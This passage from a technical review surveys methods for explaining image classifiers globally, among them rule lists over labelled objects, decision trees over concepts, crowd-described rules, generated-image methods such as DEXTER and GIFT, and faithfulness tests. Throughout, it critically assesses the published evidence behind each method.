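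The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the shortest list. Suppose "bed" is a minimal set in pictures 1 to 4, "wall and lamp" in pictures 1, 2 and 5, and "floor and sofa" in pictures 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm picks "bed" first and then needs both of the others, although those two alone cover all six pictures. But the number of extra clauses is limited. If the shortest list for 100 pictures has 5 clauses, the greedy list has at most about 23.

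The explanation for "bedroom" in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, contains these clauses with a coverage of at least 3%:

| Clause | Share of bedroom pictures |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

The clauses in "bed, or wall and bed" remain separate because they describe experiments on different pictures. In ordinary logic the second clause would be redundant, since any picture with a wall and a bed has a bed. In 26% of the pictures, the bed alone kept the score high enough. In another 25%, the bed alone was not enough, but the bed and wall together were.

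Listing the objects in a new picture is therefore not enough to apply the explanation to it. A picture with a bed and a wall fits three of the six clauses ("bed", "wall and bed" and "wall"), and only the blurring test can show which of them hold. If "wall" were read as a rule about which objects are present, it would classify almost every indoor scene as a bedroom.

By design, the list covers all the pictures used to build it. For validation pictures, which were not used to build it, coverage is the share that have at least one of their minimal sets on the list. In Vasu and colleagues' plots for "bedroom" and "street", this share rises steeply with the first few clauses and levels off at about 85% with 20 clauses.

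Two classes are a small basis for a general figure, and results from an earlier version of the method vary much more. Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Beyond Local Explanations*, measured test coverage for three networks on scenes, birds and cars. Each figure is an average over the classes:

| Pictures | Named objects or parts | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 150 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
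| Birds | 9 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Cars | 9 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

Coverage also varied between scene classes, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so one class's explanation might cover most of its pictures and another's only a quarter. The 2026 experiments used only the ten largest scene classes, which probably made high coverage easier to reach.

The 99.3% figure for cars is high but of little use to an analyst. Nine labels, including "background", allow only 511 clauses, and cars of one model have the same rigid parts in much the same places. Yet the classifier has to distinguish 196 models, most of which have doors, wheels and headlights. A clause such as "wheel and door" would show where the evidence is, but not what distinguishes a Bugatti from an Aston Martin. *Beyond Local Explanations* acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a robin recognised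 by the shape of its beak, which the word "beak" doesn't describe. The explanations are therefore not meant to classify pictures by themselves.

### One list for several classes

Because separate explanations can overlap, Vasu and colleagues also build a single ordered list of rules for all classes. Each rule has the form "if these objects, then this class", and a picture gets its class from the first rule that fits it.

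To choose the next line, the algorithm takes each minimal set and counts how many of the remaining pictures containing it received each answer from the classifier. The most common answer becomes the set's label, and pictures with any other answer count as errors. The algorithm picks the set with the fewest errors and breaks ties in favour of the set that occurs in more pictures. When no set occurs in any remaining picture, a last line assigns the most common class overall.

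This order favours rare sets. Suppose "bed" occurs in 40 pictures that the classifier calls bedrooms and 2 that it calls hotel rooms. "Bed" then has two errors, so any set that occurs in only one picture comes before it, because that set has none. Vasu and colleagues prove that if some list reproduces the classifier perfectly on the sample, their algorithm will find one, but that list could have as many lines as there are pictures.

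They tested the lists on ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, a collection of objects with labelled parts, using a convolutional network (VGG-19) and a vision transformer (ViT-B). The last column, which comes from the separate explanations of each class, shows how much of the original score remained after blurring every object in the minimal sets.

| Pictures | Network | List agrees with classifier | Score left without the explained objects |
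|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 11% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 31% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 22% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 34% |

The best list reproduces 75.7% of the classifier's decisions. Vasu and colleagues conclude that it explains about 85% of the classifiers' behaviour, apparently by dividing 75.7% by the classifiers' accuracy of about 90%, which gives 84%. The division isn't justified, because they define the list's accuracy as its agreement with the classifier's decisions, and the classifier makes a decision on every picture, including the 10% it gets wrong. A perfect list would therefore agree with it 100% of the time.

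The step would be unreliable even if 75.7% were the list's agreement with the correct labels. Suppose the classifier is right about 90 pictures out of 100 and the list about 76. They could agree on as few as 66 pictures, if the list got all 10 of the classifier's mistakes right, or as many as 86, if it repeated all 10. The 84% estimate is near the top of that range.

For Pascal-Parts, the list disagrees with the classifier on nearly half the pictures. The parts that are enough for a decision often don't identify the class, since a head and a leg could be enough for a horse, a cow or a sheep.

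### Decision trees over extracted concepts

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) introduces TreeICE, which needs no labelled objects because it starts from the concepts that ICE extracts with non-negative matrix factorisation. TreeICE gives each picture one score per concept and trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's answer from these scores. Each branching point shows five example pictures of a concept, and the branch taken depends on whether the new picture is similar to them. For one group of bird species, two concepts were enough to identify the olive-sided flycatcher.

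The tree is a surrogate, a simpler function that computes the classifier's output from the explanation alone. ICE also has a surrogate, which multiplies the concept scores by the network's weights and adds the results. Mutahar and Miller compared the two on a ResNet-50, using groups of 4 to 14 bird species and between 5 and 30 concepts. On average, the weighted sum matched the network's prediction on 88.9% of test pictures and the tree on 78.7%.

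A tree tends to lose accuracy because it tests one concept at a time. Suppose the network chooses a warbler whenever the score for "yellow body" is higher than the score for "grey wing". A weighted sum can reproduce this with one subtraction. A tree can compare each score only with fixed thresholds, so it has to approximate the rule in steps, such as checking whether yellow is above 2 and, if so, whether grey is below 2. More branches make the steps finer but the tree harder to read. In these experiments, agreement with the correct labels hardly improved when trees grew beyond ten levels.

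With only five concepts, the result was reversed. The weighted sum's agreement fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%. One likely reason is that the weighted sum keeps the network's original weights and lacks whatever the five concepts leave out. The tree learns from the network's answers, so it can use the remaining concepts as substitutes for the missing ones. That improves behavioural faithfulness, but a branch in the tree may stand in for something else the network uses.

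Mutahar and Miller asked 70 online workers to predict the network's answer for six pictures, choosing from four species each time. Workers given decision trees were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those given weighted sums, and both groups took about the same time. A tree for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be much larger than one for four species, so the advantage may not carry over to larger problems.

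### Rules from regions that people describe

Labelled datasets and automatic extraction both restrict which concepts a rule can mention. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) introduces SECA, a system that instead uses people's descriptions of what they see. SECA computes saliency maps for a sample of pictures, and annotators draw boxes around the highlighted regions and describe each one, for example as "cross" and "orange". Software then merges synonyms and builds a table with one row per picture and a yes-or-no column for each concept.

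Anyone can then query the table with "and", "or" and "not". SECA uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly a concept or combination of concepts is associated with the classifier's answer. It also searches for rules automatically and trains decision trees on the table. For a classifier distinguishing ambulances from vans, the absence of both stripes and a flashing light was associated with the answer "van" (V = 0.47). Vasu and colleagues' clauses could not express this because they don't cover missing objects.

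Balayn and colleagues tested SECA by planting cues in photographs of pedestrians before training classifiers to recognise gender. In the hardest test, they printed white dates alone or yellow dates with times on pictures of women, and yellow dates alone or white dates with times on pictures of men. Neither the colour nor the presence of a time was enough on its own to predict the label. SECA ranked yellow hours and minutes first, with a value of 0.60, and white minutes next, with 0.53, so it found the combinations of colour and time. In other tests, they compared SECA with ACE, an automatic method that mainly returned colours, often without making clear which objects they belonged to.

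These tests are less independent than they seem. Balayn and colleagues designed SECA to use descriptions written by crowd workers, but in the main experiments they wrote the descriptions themselves, for 300 pictures per task. They knew which cues they had planted, such as a date, which a crowd worker might not have thought worth describing.

SECA also measures association without changing any pictures. In one test with printed text, it linked coats to the classifier's answer because the text often appeared next to a coat and the saliency maps highlighted both. Coats appeared in the highlighted regions of 13% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men. The association was weak, at 0.19, and Balayn and colleagues recommend caution with values below 0.2. A stronger coincidental association would exceed that threshold, and only an experiment, such as removing the coat, could show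 whether the classifier used it.

### Sufficient and contrastive concepts

Even if a rule shows that a bed is enough for a classifier to predict "bedroom", the classifier may not need the bed to make that prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of both sufficiency and necessity in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

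Suppose a classifier labels an image "ship" if it detects either a harbour or both a boat and the sea. For an image containing all three, the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}. Changing the label requires removing the harbour and either the boat or the sea, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, sea}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive explanation, and one search algorithm uses this relationship to find both kinds at once.

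The method doesn't need labelled pictures. It converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's format with a linear map, and gets a concept vector for each word from CLIP's text encoder. To erase a concept, it changes the converted activations so that the concept's score becomes zero, converts them back, and runs the rest of the classifier on them. Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 words.

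Proving that 10 out of 300 concepts are sufficient would require testing every way of keeping or erasing the other 290, about 2²⁹⁰ combinations, which is far too many to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore erase all 290 at once and assume that restoring any of them won't change the answer. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the classes and the network. At the lower end, supposedly sufficient sets failed almost half the checks, so "sufficient" is too strong a word there.

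Contrastive explanations are more secure because a single run shows that erasing the set changes the answer. Canizales and colleagues prove that their simplified definition of a minimal contrastive set doesn't depend on the assumption. But two of their three search algorithms shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, which can miss a much smaller set if the assumption fails.

A single picture can have hundreds or even thousands of explanations, so they need summarising. Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation recurs and choose a few greedily, much as Vasu and colleagues do. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture they analysed. For trucks that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, erasing the concept "civic", presumably named after the car model, changed the classifier's answer in 75% of pictures, and erasing "van" changed it in 65%. This helps find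 the cause of an error by identifying the concepts that led the classifier away from the right answer.

Other explanations are hard to believe. Sufficient concepts for satellite pictures of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one set for ships contained "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier might respond to something that resembles these words in CLIP, or the conversion between the two sets of activations could have introduced them. Canizales and colleagues suspect that poor conversion partly explains why VGG19 had the least plausible explanations. The results also depend on how they erased the concepts. For cars, one erasure method most often returned "taxi" and the absence of "flight", while another returned "civic" and the combination of "wheel" with the absence of "barrier".

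### What each method guarantees and costs

| Method | What one line of the summary establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy and strategic cluster graphs | These pictures had similar local explanations | A saliency map or concept scores for every picture |
| Vasu and colleagues | In the counted pictures, these objects alone kept 95% of the score | Labelled objects and many runs of the classifier, but no access to its activations |
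| Mutahar and Miller | Pictures on this branch usually received this answer | Activations, but no labelled objects |
| Balayn and colleagues | The concept and the answer occurred together more often than chance would predict | People to describe a few hundred pictures |
| Canizales and colleagues | Erasing these concepts changed the answer, or erasing all the others did not | Activations, CLIP and a list of words |

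Computing times differ widely. Beam search took about a tenth of a second per image in *Beyond Local Explanations*. The fastest version of Canizales and colleagues' method took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, but other versions took hours, and some did not finish within the 10-hour limit.

### How the summaries fail

The six "bedroom" clauses account for at most 70% of the pictures, and possibly fewer because some pictures may count towards more than one clause. The remaining 30% or more must depend on clauses that each cover less than 3%, so there are probably at least ten of them. Canizales and colleagues similarly found a few common explanations and many rare ones, and concluded that only the common ones need human attention. Ignoring the rare ones is reasonable for learning how a classifier usually works, but not for finding its faults. The horse classifier's source tag was easy to find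 because it appeared in about a fifth of the pictures. If it had appeared in one picture in 50, it would have been below the cut-off in the "bedroom" table. An analyst looking for faults could start with the rare clauses that apply to misclassified pictures.

**Cues missing from the vocabulary.** A source tag has no label in a dataset of furniture and walls, so Vasu and colleagues' method could only attribute its effect to "background" or to an object behind it. Any score that remains after blurring all the explained objects may come from such a missing cue. ViT-B kept about a third of its original score, so it was probably using something outside the explanation, although blurred objects can still be recognisable.

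Canizales and colleagues test the vocabulary more directly by erasing every concept in it. If the classifier's answer stays the same, the words don't capture what it used. For CLIP used as a classifier, two of the three erasure methods changed the answer for fewer than half of the pictures when the vocabulary had 50 words. With 150 words, all three changed it for at least 75%. They leave out pictures that fail this test before calculating coverage, so ten explanations that cover "every" picture cover only the pictures that the vocabulary could explain.

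SECA has the least restricted vocabulary of the rule-based methods because annotators can describe anything in a highlighted region. But they may overlook a faint watermark or have no word for a texture.

A rule can account for many decisions in the sample used to derive it but few on new pictures. In *Beyond Local Explanations*, the clause "background, cabinet and wall" accounted for 15% of the coverage of kitchens in the training pictures and 3% in the test pictures. An analyst who saw only the training percentage would mistake the clause for one of the classifier's main strategies.

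Decision trees carry a greater risk of overfitting because they choose from so many possible rules. One of SECA's trees contained the rule that a pedestrian is male if the highlighted regions show no long hair, ear, background, black or road. It was right for 24 of the 25 pictures it applied to. But the table had only 300 rows, and its 78 yes-or-no columns allow about 676 million rules with five conditions. A tree examines only a few of these, but it selects the ones that fit best, and some will fit well by chance. Balayn and colleagues recognised this overfitting and recommend using only the top levels of a tree when there are few pictures.

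The simplest protection is to build the summary on one set of pictures and report its coverage or agreement on another. Canizales and colleagues also split the pictures in half, summarised each half and compared the five most common explanations. These were similar in most cases, which suggests that the most common explanations are fairly reliable even where the rest depend on the sample.

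## Generating or editing images and describing the results in words

The rules and clusters described so far depend on cues that someone has labelled, extracted or noticed in existing images. Another approach is to generate images that a classifier scores highly for a class, or to edit existing ones until its prediction changes. Recent methods then use language models to describe these images.

### Feature visualisation

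Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, searches for an image that maximises a chosen neuron's activation or a chosen logit. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that value, then changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, keeping the network's weights fixed.

Without further constraints, the result usually looks like noise to people, even when the classifier labels it confidently. Researchers therefore maximise

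n(x) − λR(x)

where n(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty might discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, for example. Another option is to search only among images that a generative model can produce.

These constraints make the image readable, but they also add content unrelated to the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to stripes, so a plain striped pattern and a realistic zebra on grass both give an activation of 10. If the penalty is 6 for the pattern and 1 for the zebra, their totals are 4 and 9, and the search returns the zebra. An analyst might conclude that the neuron detects animals, although everything in the image except the stripes came from the penalty.

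### Criticisms of feature visualisation

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw reference images for one channel of a convolutional network, then chose which of two new photographs activated that channel strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the channel, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs, and the advantage held in most layers and for both experts and lay people.

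People shown optimised images still did much better than chance, and the task probably favoured photographs because the images to be judged were photographs too. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, whose 2017 visualisations Borowski and colleagues tested, had also argued that optimisation can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside it. Zebra photographs can't do this, because most of them show stripes, fur and grass together. The argument is weaker for images from a generative model, which tend to include the grass as well.

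A more serious criticism is that a visualisation can be completely wrong. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes networks built to behave normally on photographs but show arbitrary pictures when someone visualises their neurons. This is possible because optimised images differ from photographs, so a circuit in the network can detect them and switch to a different response. For example, a developer could in principle use this to hide a classifier's reliance on race from an auditor.

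*Don't trust your eyes* also found that networks that hadn't been modified to mislead process visualisations very differently from photographs, so a visualisation may show a response that plays little part in everyday decisions. The paper proves that feature visualisation can reliably characterise only a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. This makes sense because the image that maximises a function reveals little about its values on other images. The paper suggests designing networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

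### DEXTER: from generated images to a report

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, note that activation maximisation fell out of favour partly because its images are hard to interpret. Their method searches for words instead of pixels:

1. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills in the blanks in a short sentence describing a picture.
2. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
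3. The classifier scores the image for the target class.
4. The method calculates how to raise this score and adjusts a list of numbers, called a soft prompt, that influences BERT's choice of words. Everything else stays fixed.
5. After many repetitions, the method generates 50 images with the best words. A vision-language model writes a caption for each, and a second instance turns the captions into a report on how the classifier recognises the class.

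The method works without the classifier's training data, so it is useful when the data are private or lost. But it needs access to the classifier's gradients, and optimising the words takes about ten minutes per class.

The training signal passes back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT, and is very weak by the time it reaches the soft prompt. DEXTER therefore tracks the word with the best average result for each blank and also trains the soft prompt to make BERT predict that word. This step raised the average number of generated images that activated the target from 12 to 75 out of 100.

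Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes. Annotators had labelled the features of interest as core (part of the object) in 15 classes and as spurious (such as a typical background) in the other 15. The table shows how many images out of 100 activated the target.

| Prompt | Spurious features | Core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
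| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For core features, DEXTER did barely better than the class name alone. Its advantage was finding spurious features, which are more useful to someone looking for faults. For the class "dog sled", for example, annotators labelled all five of the most active features as spurious, and none of them included a sled. Results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 points for DEXTER's spurious features.

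#### Evidence from people and from retraining

In a study with 100 online participants, Carnemolla and colleagues showed images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer next to heatmaps of the regions that a classifier used. Participants more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images, and a similarity in shape, texture or colour with DiffExplainer's. They reported no similarity less often for DEXTER's images. This suggests that DEXTER's images are recognisable, but the study didn't test whether participants could predict the classifier's decisions.

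Participants also rated DEXTER's reports on classifiers trained to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one version of the training data, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one. On a scale from 1 to 5, reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.15 and reports on the unbiased one averaged 3.89. But Carnemolla and colleagues had told participants about the biases in the data, so the ratings don't show whether a reader could discover a bias from a report.

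They also measured how similar in meaning the reports were to others written from the real training images, and the average was 0.90 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two reports about young faces would probably score high even if only one mentioned gender.

The strongest evidence comes from using DEXTER's words to correct a classifier. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, and classifiers often fail to recognise blond men. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to find words associated with each class, then CLIP to find the training pictures that matched them. They retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results.

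Accuracy for the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% when the same retraining method used the true group labels. On a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, the corresponding figures were 90.5%, 62.6% and 89.9%. DEXTER's words were therefore about as useful as the true group labels. This application needs a dataset, though, because the matching and the retraining both use real pictures.

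### GIFT: from edited images to tested hypotheses

DEXTER describes images that the classifier scores highly, but some of their content may be irrelevant to the score. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from pairs of images that the classifier labels differently, and tests each proposed explanation by editing more images. GIFT has four stages.

A counterfactual pair consists of an original image and a version changed as little as possible so that the classifier changes its answer. For a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right, the original might show an empty road and the counterfactual the same road with parked cars. A generative model keeps the changes meaningful, because otherwise pixel noise that nobody can see could easily change the answer.

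A vision-language model compares the two images and writes a caption describing what changed. One caption for the driving classifier listed parked cars on both sides of a previously empty lane, along with closer buildings, a cloudier sky and a brighter dashboard. Together, these changes altered the classifier's answer, but a single pair of images doesn't show which of them mattered.

A large language model proposes hypotheses by looking for patterns in all the captions and the direction in which each answer changed. If a red metal ball becomes brown and the answer changes from 1 to 0, the classifier might be detecting red things, red metal things or the absence of brown things. Other pairs can rule some of these out. The language model doesn't receive the names of the classes, which makes it harder to guess what the classifier detects from general knowledge.

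To test its hypotheses, GIFT first uses a model that answers questions about images to check which images contain each proposed concept. It discards concepts whose presence has little statistical association with the classifier's output. For each remaining concept, it uses an image editor to add the concept to images without it and remove it from images that have it, then runs the classifier on the edited images.

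### The causal concept effect

GIFT measures the result of these edits with the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Let M be 1 if the classifier gives the answer of interest and 0 otherwise. The effect of a concept on one image is

M(image with the concept) − M(image without the concept)

The two images are the original and its edited version. CaCE is the average of these effects over all the images tested.

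Suppose an analyst tests 100 faces to find out whether glasses make a classifier more likely to label a face "old". An effect of +1 means the classifier labels the face "old" with glasses and "young" without them, and −1 means the reverse.

| Edit | Faces | Effect +1 | Effect −1 | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove glasses | 40 | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Add glasses | 60 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 6 | 70 |

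The CaCE is (24 − 6) / 100, or 18%. But if glasses had an effect of +1 on 15 faces and −1 on another 15, the average would be zero even though the glasses changed 30 decisions. Snow in the wolf example has the same problem. The first preprint took the absolute value of CaCE, but this doesn't help because the opposite effects have already cancelled out in the average.

In a revised preprint, Zablocki and colleagues added a second measure, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause, or PNS. For the answer "old", it is the share of faces with an effect of +1, so it would be 24% in the first case and 15% in the second. They proved that CaCE equals the PNS for one answer minus the PNS for the other. A large gap between CaCE and PNS therefore means that the concept sometimes has the opposite effect.

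PNS can't recover concepts that GIFT discards before the editing test. A concept that raises the score in half of the pictures and lowers it in the other half may show no overall association with the answer and be discarded.

### Results with planted rules

An explanation of an ordinary classifier is hard to check because nobody knows what rule the classifier follows. Zablocki and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on simple rules and tested whether GIFT could recover them. The images came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of objects with various shapes, colours and materials. The researchers trained two types of network on each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object" and "contains a yellow rubber object", which gave 12 classifiers. All were at least 96% accurate, so they had probably learned the intended rules or something very close to them.

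In 11 of the 12 cases, the correct rule had the highest CaCE. In the other case, the correct rule was "red metal object", but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers combined the two rules by hand, the effect was 61.6%. The test could therefore identify the correct rule only after someone had proposed it.

When Zablocki and colleagues replaced the change captions with separate descriptions of each image, the language model proposed the correct rule in only 4 of the 12 cases. This supports describing the differences directly. However, the change captions came from a model trained on CLEVR, while the separate descriptions came from a general-purpose model, so some of the improvement may be due to that training. The change-captioning model also couldn't describe changes in shape or size, and the researchers left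 out rules that depended on them.

The CLEVR results also show how accurate the editing test is. If a classifier follows a rule exactly and every edit works, the CaCE for that rule should be 100%. The measured effects of the correct rules ranged from 24% to 72%. The effect was lowest for "metal object", perhaps because a scene can contain several metal objects and the editor has to remove all of them. A complete explanation can therefore have a CaCE of only 24%, and percentages for different concepts aren't directly comparable.

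Irrelevant edits can also appear to have an effect. For one classifier that detected red metal objects, the measured effect of rubber objects was 8.6%. Small differences between rules can be misleading too. For one of the networks trained to detect metal objects, "metal object" scored 37.4% and "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two of the roughly 200 images tested.

### Results with faces and driving scenes

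In the revised preprint, GIFT proposed 27 concepts for a classifier that labels CelebA faces "old" or "young", ranging from wrinkles to a low camera angle. Before editing images, GIFT discards some concepts based on their statistical association with the classifier's answer. This measure runs from 0%, meaning no association, to 100%, meaning that the answer reveals exactly which faces have the concept.

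| Concept | CaCE | PNS | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses and both kinds of wrinkles | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Eye wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |

A receding hairline had the strongest association of any single concept but the smallest effect in the table. This illustrates why association isn't enough, although the editor may also be worse at changing hairlines than at adding glasses. Glasses had the largest effect, and Zablocki and colleagues suggest that this reflects a bias in the training data, where people with glasses are more often labelled old. The gap between the two measures implies that glasses had the opposite effect on 4.5% of the faces.

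The researchers interpret the small effects of single concepts as a sign that the classifier doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. But most of these effects are no larger than the 8.6% measured for an irrelevant concept in CLEVR. The effects also changed between versions of the experiment. In the first preprint, a receding hairline had an effect of 6.5%, three times its effect in the revised one. The combined effect is more convincing because it is much larger, but the researchers chose the combinations by hand after seeing the first results.

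The most realistic test used photographs taken from cars. Zemni and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a car can turn right, and planted a bias by labelling pictures with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". From about 150 pairs of images, GIFT produced 13 candidate explanations. Three had substantial effects: dense traffic (51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%). The planted bias ranked second, so a person still had to notice that traffic on the left shouldn't prevent a right turn.

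The discovery also depended on the cut-off for discarding concepts. In the first preprint, the association between traffic in the left lane and the classifier's answer was 10.3%. The revised preprint gives a cut-off of 15%, which would discard a concept with that score before the editing test.

#### Comparing GIFT with people

Zemni and colleagues had already tested whether people could find this bias. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) summarises their results for two groups of 20 people. One group saw only pictures and the classifier's answers, while the other also saw counterfactual images.

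| Group | Correctly predicted the classifier's answer | Found the bias |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 52% | 0% |
| Counterfactual images | 70% | 65% |

The counterfactual images helped considerably, but 35% of the people who saw them still missed the bias. The sample was only 20 people, so the true share who would find the bias could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

Zablocki's slides add a row crediting GIFT with 100% detection. The preprint records only that GIFT listed the bias, so the 100% isn't comparable with the share of people who found it. It would be fairer to give GIFT's list to a third group and ask them what was wrong with the classifier. They would probably do well, since the list names the left lane, but some might accept "dense traffic" as a sufficient explanation.

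The preprint's other comparisons are more informative. A language model given only the class names suggested generic biases and missed the left lane. It also missed the bias when given separate descriptions of the images instead of change captions. Finding the bias reliably took at least 20 pairs, compared with about three for the CLEVR rules, where the captions contained fewer mistakes.

Zablocki and colleagues published GIFT in a journal in 2026, with the same four stages and three datasets. The title changed from "A Framework for" to "A Framework Towards" global, interpretable and faithful explanations. The new wording is more accurate because the results depend so heavily on the quality of the editing.

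### DiffEx

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) introduced DiffEx, which also edits images and measures how the classifier's output changes. A vision-language model lists features, which can include both beards in general and specific styles of beard. DiffEx then finds the features whose edits change the classifier's score the most. It can explain classifiers of faces, animals and more complex images, such as outfits classified as formal or casual.

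DiffEx is simpler than GIFT because it doesn't need to work out hypotheses from pairs of images. It also measures changes in the score, so it can detect an effect too small to change the classifier's answer. But its list comes from a model of what people usually notice in such pictures, not from the classifier's own decisions. It would be good for finding which facial features affect an age classifier, but might miss something as unexpected as traffic in the left lane.

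### What readability costs

Sentences are much easier to understand than concept vectors or pairs of images. A description such as "traffic in the left lane" needs no further interpretation, but each model used to produce it can introduce errors.

**The image generator** limits what an explanation can contain. The horse classifier described earlier relied on a small source tag in the corner of the photograph. To reveal this, DEXTER would have to find words that make Stable Diffusion draw such a tag, and GIFT's generator would have to add or remove one. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that some counterfactual generators can't reveal whether an object's position matters, so they used a different one for driving scenes.

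**The captioner** can overlook the important change or describe one that didn't happen. Zablocki and colleagues occasionally saw it describe nonexistent changes in both faces and driving scenes. Training a captioner to write explanations can make this worse. Sammani and Deligiannis argue in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* that models trained on human-written explanations learn to produce what the annotators wanted, which may not match the classifier's reasoning.

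The language model can combine accurate captions into a plausible but false pattern. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for this by adding the most prominent visual cue from each DEXTER report to the prompt for new images. The classifier's scores increased, which suggests that these cues were genuine. The check doesn't cover the other claims in the reports, and it can't reveal cues missing from them.

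GIFT's editing test is more thorough because it checks each hypothesis that passes the first filter. It can catch many false claims from the captioner and the language model, but it can't find a cue missing from their output.

**The editor** is the most difficult source of error because GIFT uses it to check everything else. When it removes a car, it may also leave a smear on the road or change the lighting, and the classifier may respond to that instead of to the car's absence. The CLEVR results show that the editor can also make a correct rule look weak.

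*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) avoids this problem by checking descriptions without editing images. Its method, FaithTrace, converts a phrase into a direction in the classifier's activation space and measures how strongly the prediction changes along it. However, FaithTrace relies on a vision-language model to match the phrase with the right direction, so a poor match could make the wrong phrase look important.

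Someone using GIFT could estimate the editor's errors by including concepts that shouldn't matter, such as a parked bicycle on the far pavement, and ignoring any effect no larger than the ones those concepts produce. It would also help to plant a known cue in a copy of the classifier, as Zemni and colleagues did, and measure its effect with the editor.

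## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier

GIFT's editing test measures one proposed concept at a time. It can show that glasses make a classifier more likely to label a face "old", but not whether a complete list of concepts and importances accounts for the classifier's answers. To test the complete list, an analyst has to predict the classifier's answers from the explanation alone and compare them with the actual answers.

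### A surrogate and a distance

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define a faithfulness test by two choices. The surrogate s turns the explanation of a picture, E(x), into predicted outputs. The distance d measures how far these are from the classifier's own outputs. The result of the test is

error = average of d(f(x), s(E(x))) over the test pictures

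An explanation is completely faithful if this error is zero for every possible picture.

Older tests fit the same definition. In Craven and Shavlik's test of TREPAN's fidelity, the tree was the surrogate, and the distance was 0 if the tree and the network gave the same label and 1 if they didn't. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 publications, going back to 1995, that compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model.

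Agreement on the top class is easy to understand, but it leaves out most of the output. Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for "wolf", 0.2 for "husky" and 0.1 for "fox", while the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. They agree because both rank "wolf" highest, but their probabilities differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.6. This total counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so the surrogate has misplaced 0.3 of the probability. Someone who used the surrogate to predict the classifier's most likely mistake would choose "fox" instead of "husky".

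### Deletion tests

Many papers introducing concept methods instead used a deletion test, which removes concepts in order of importance and records the classifier's score after each removal, or an insertion test, which adds the concepts back.

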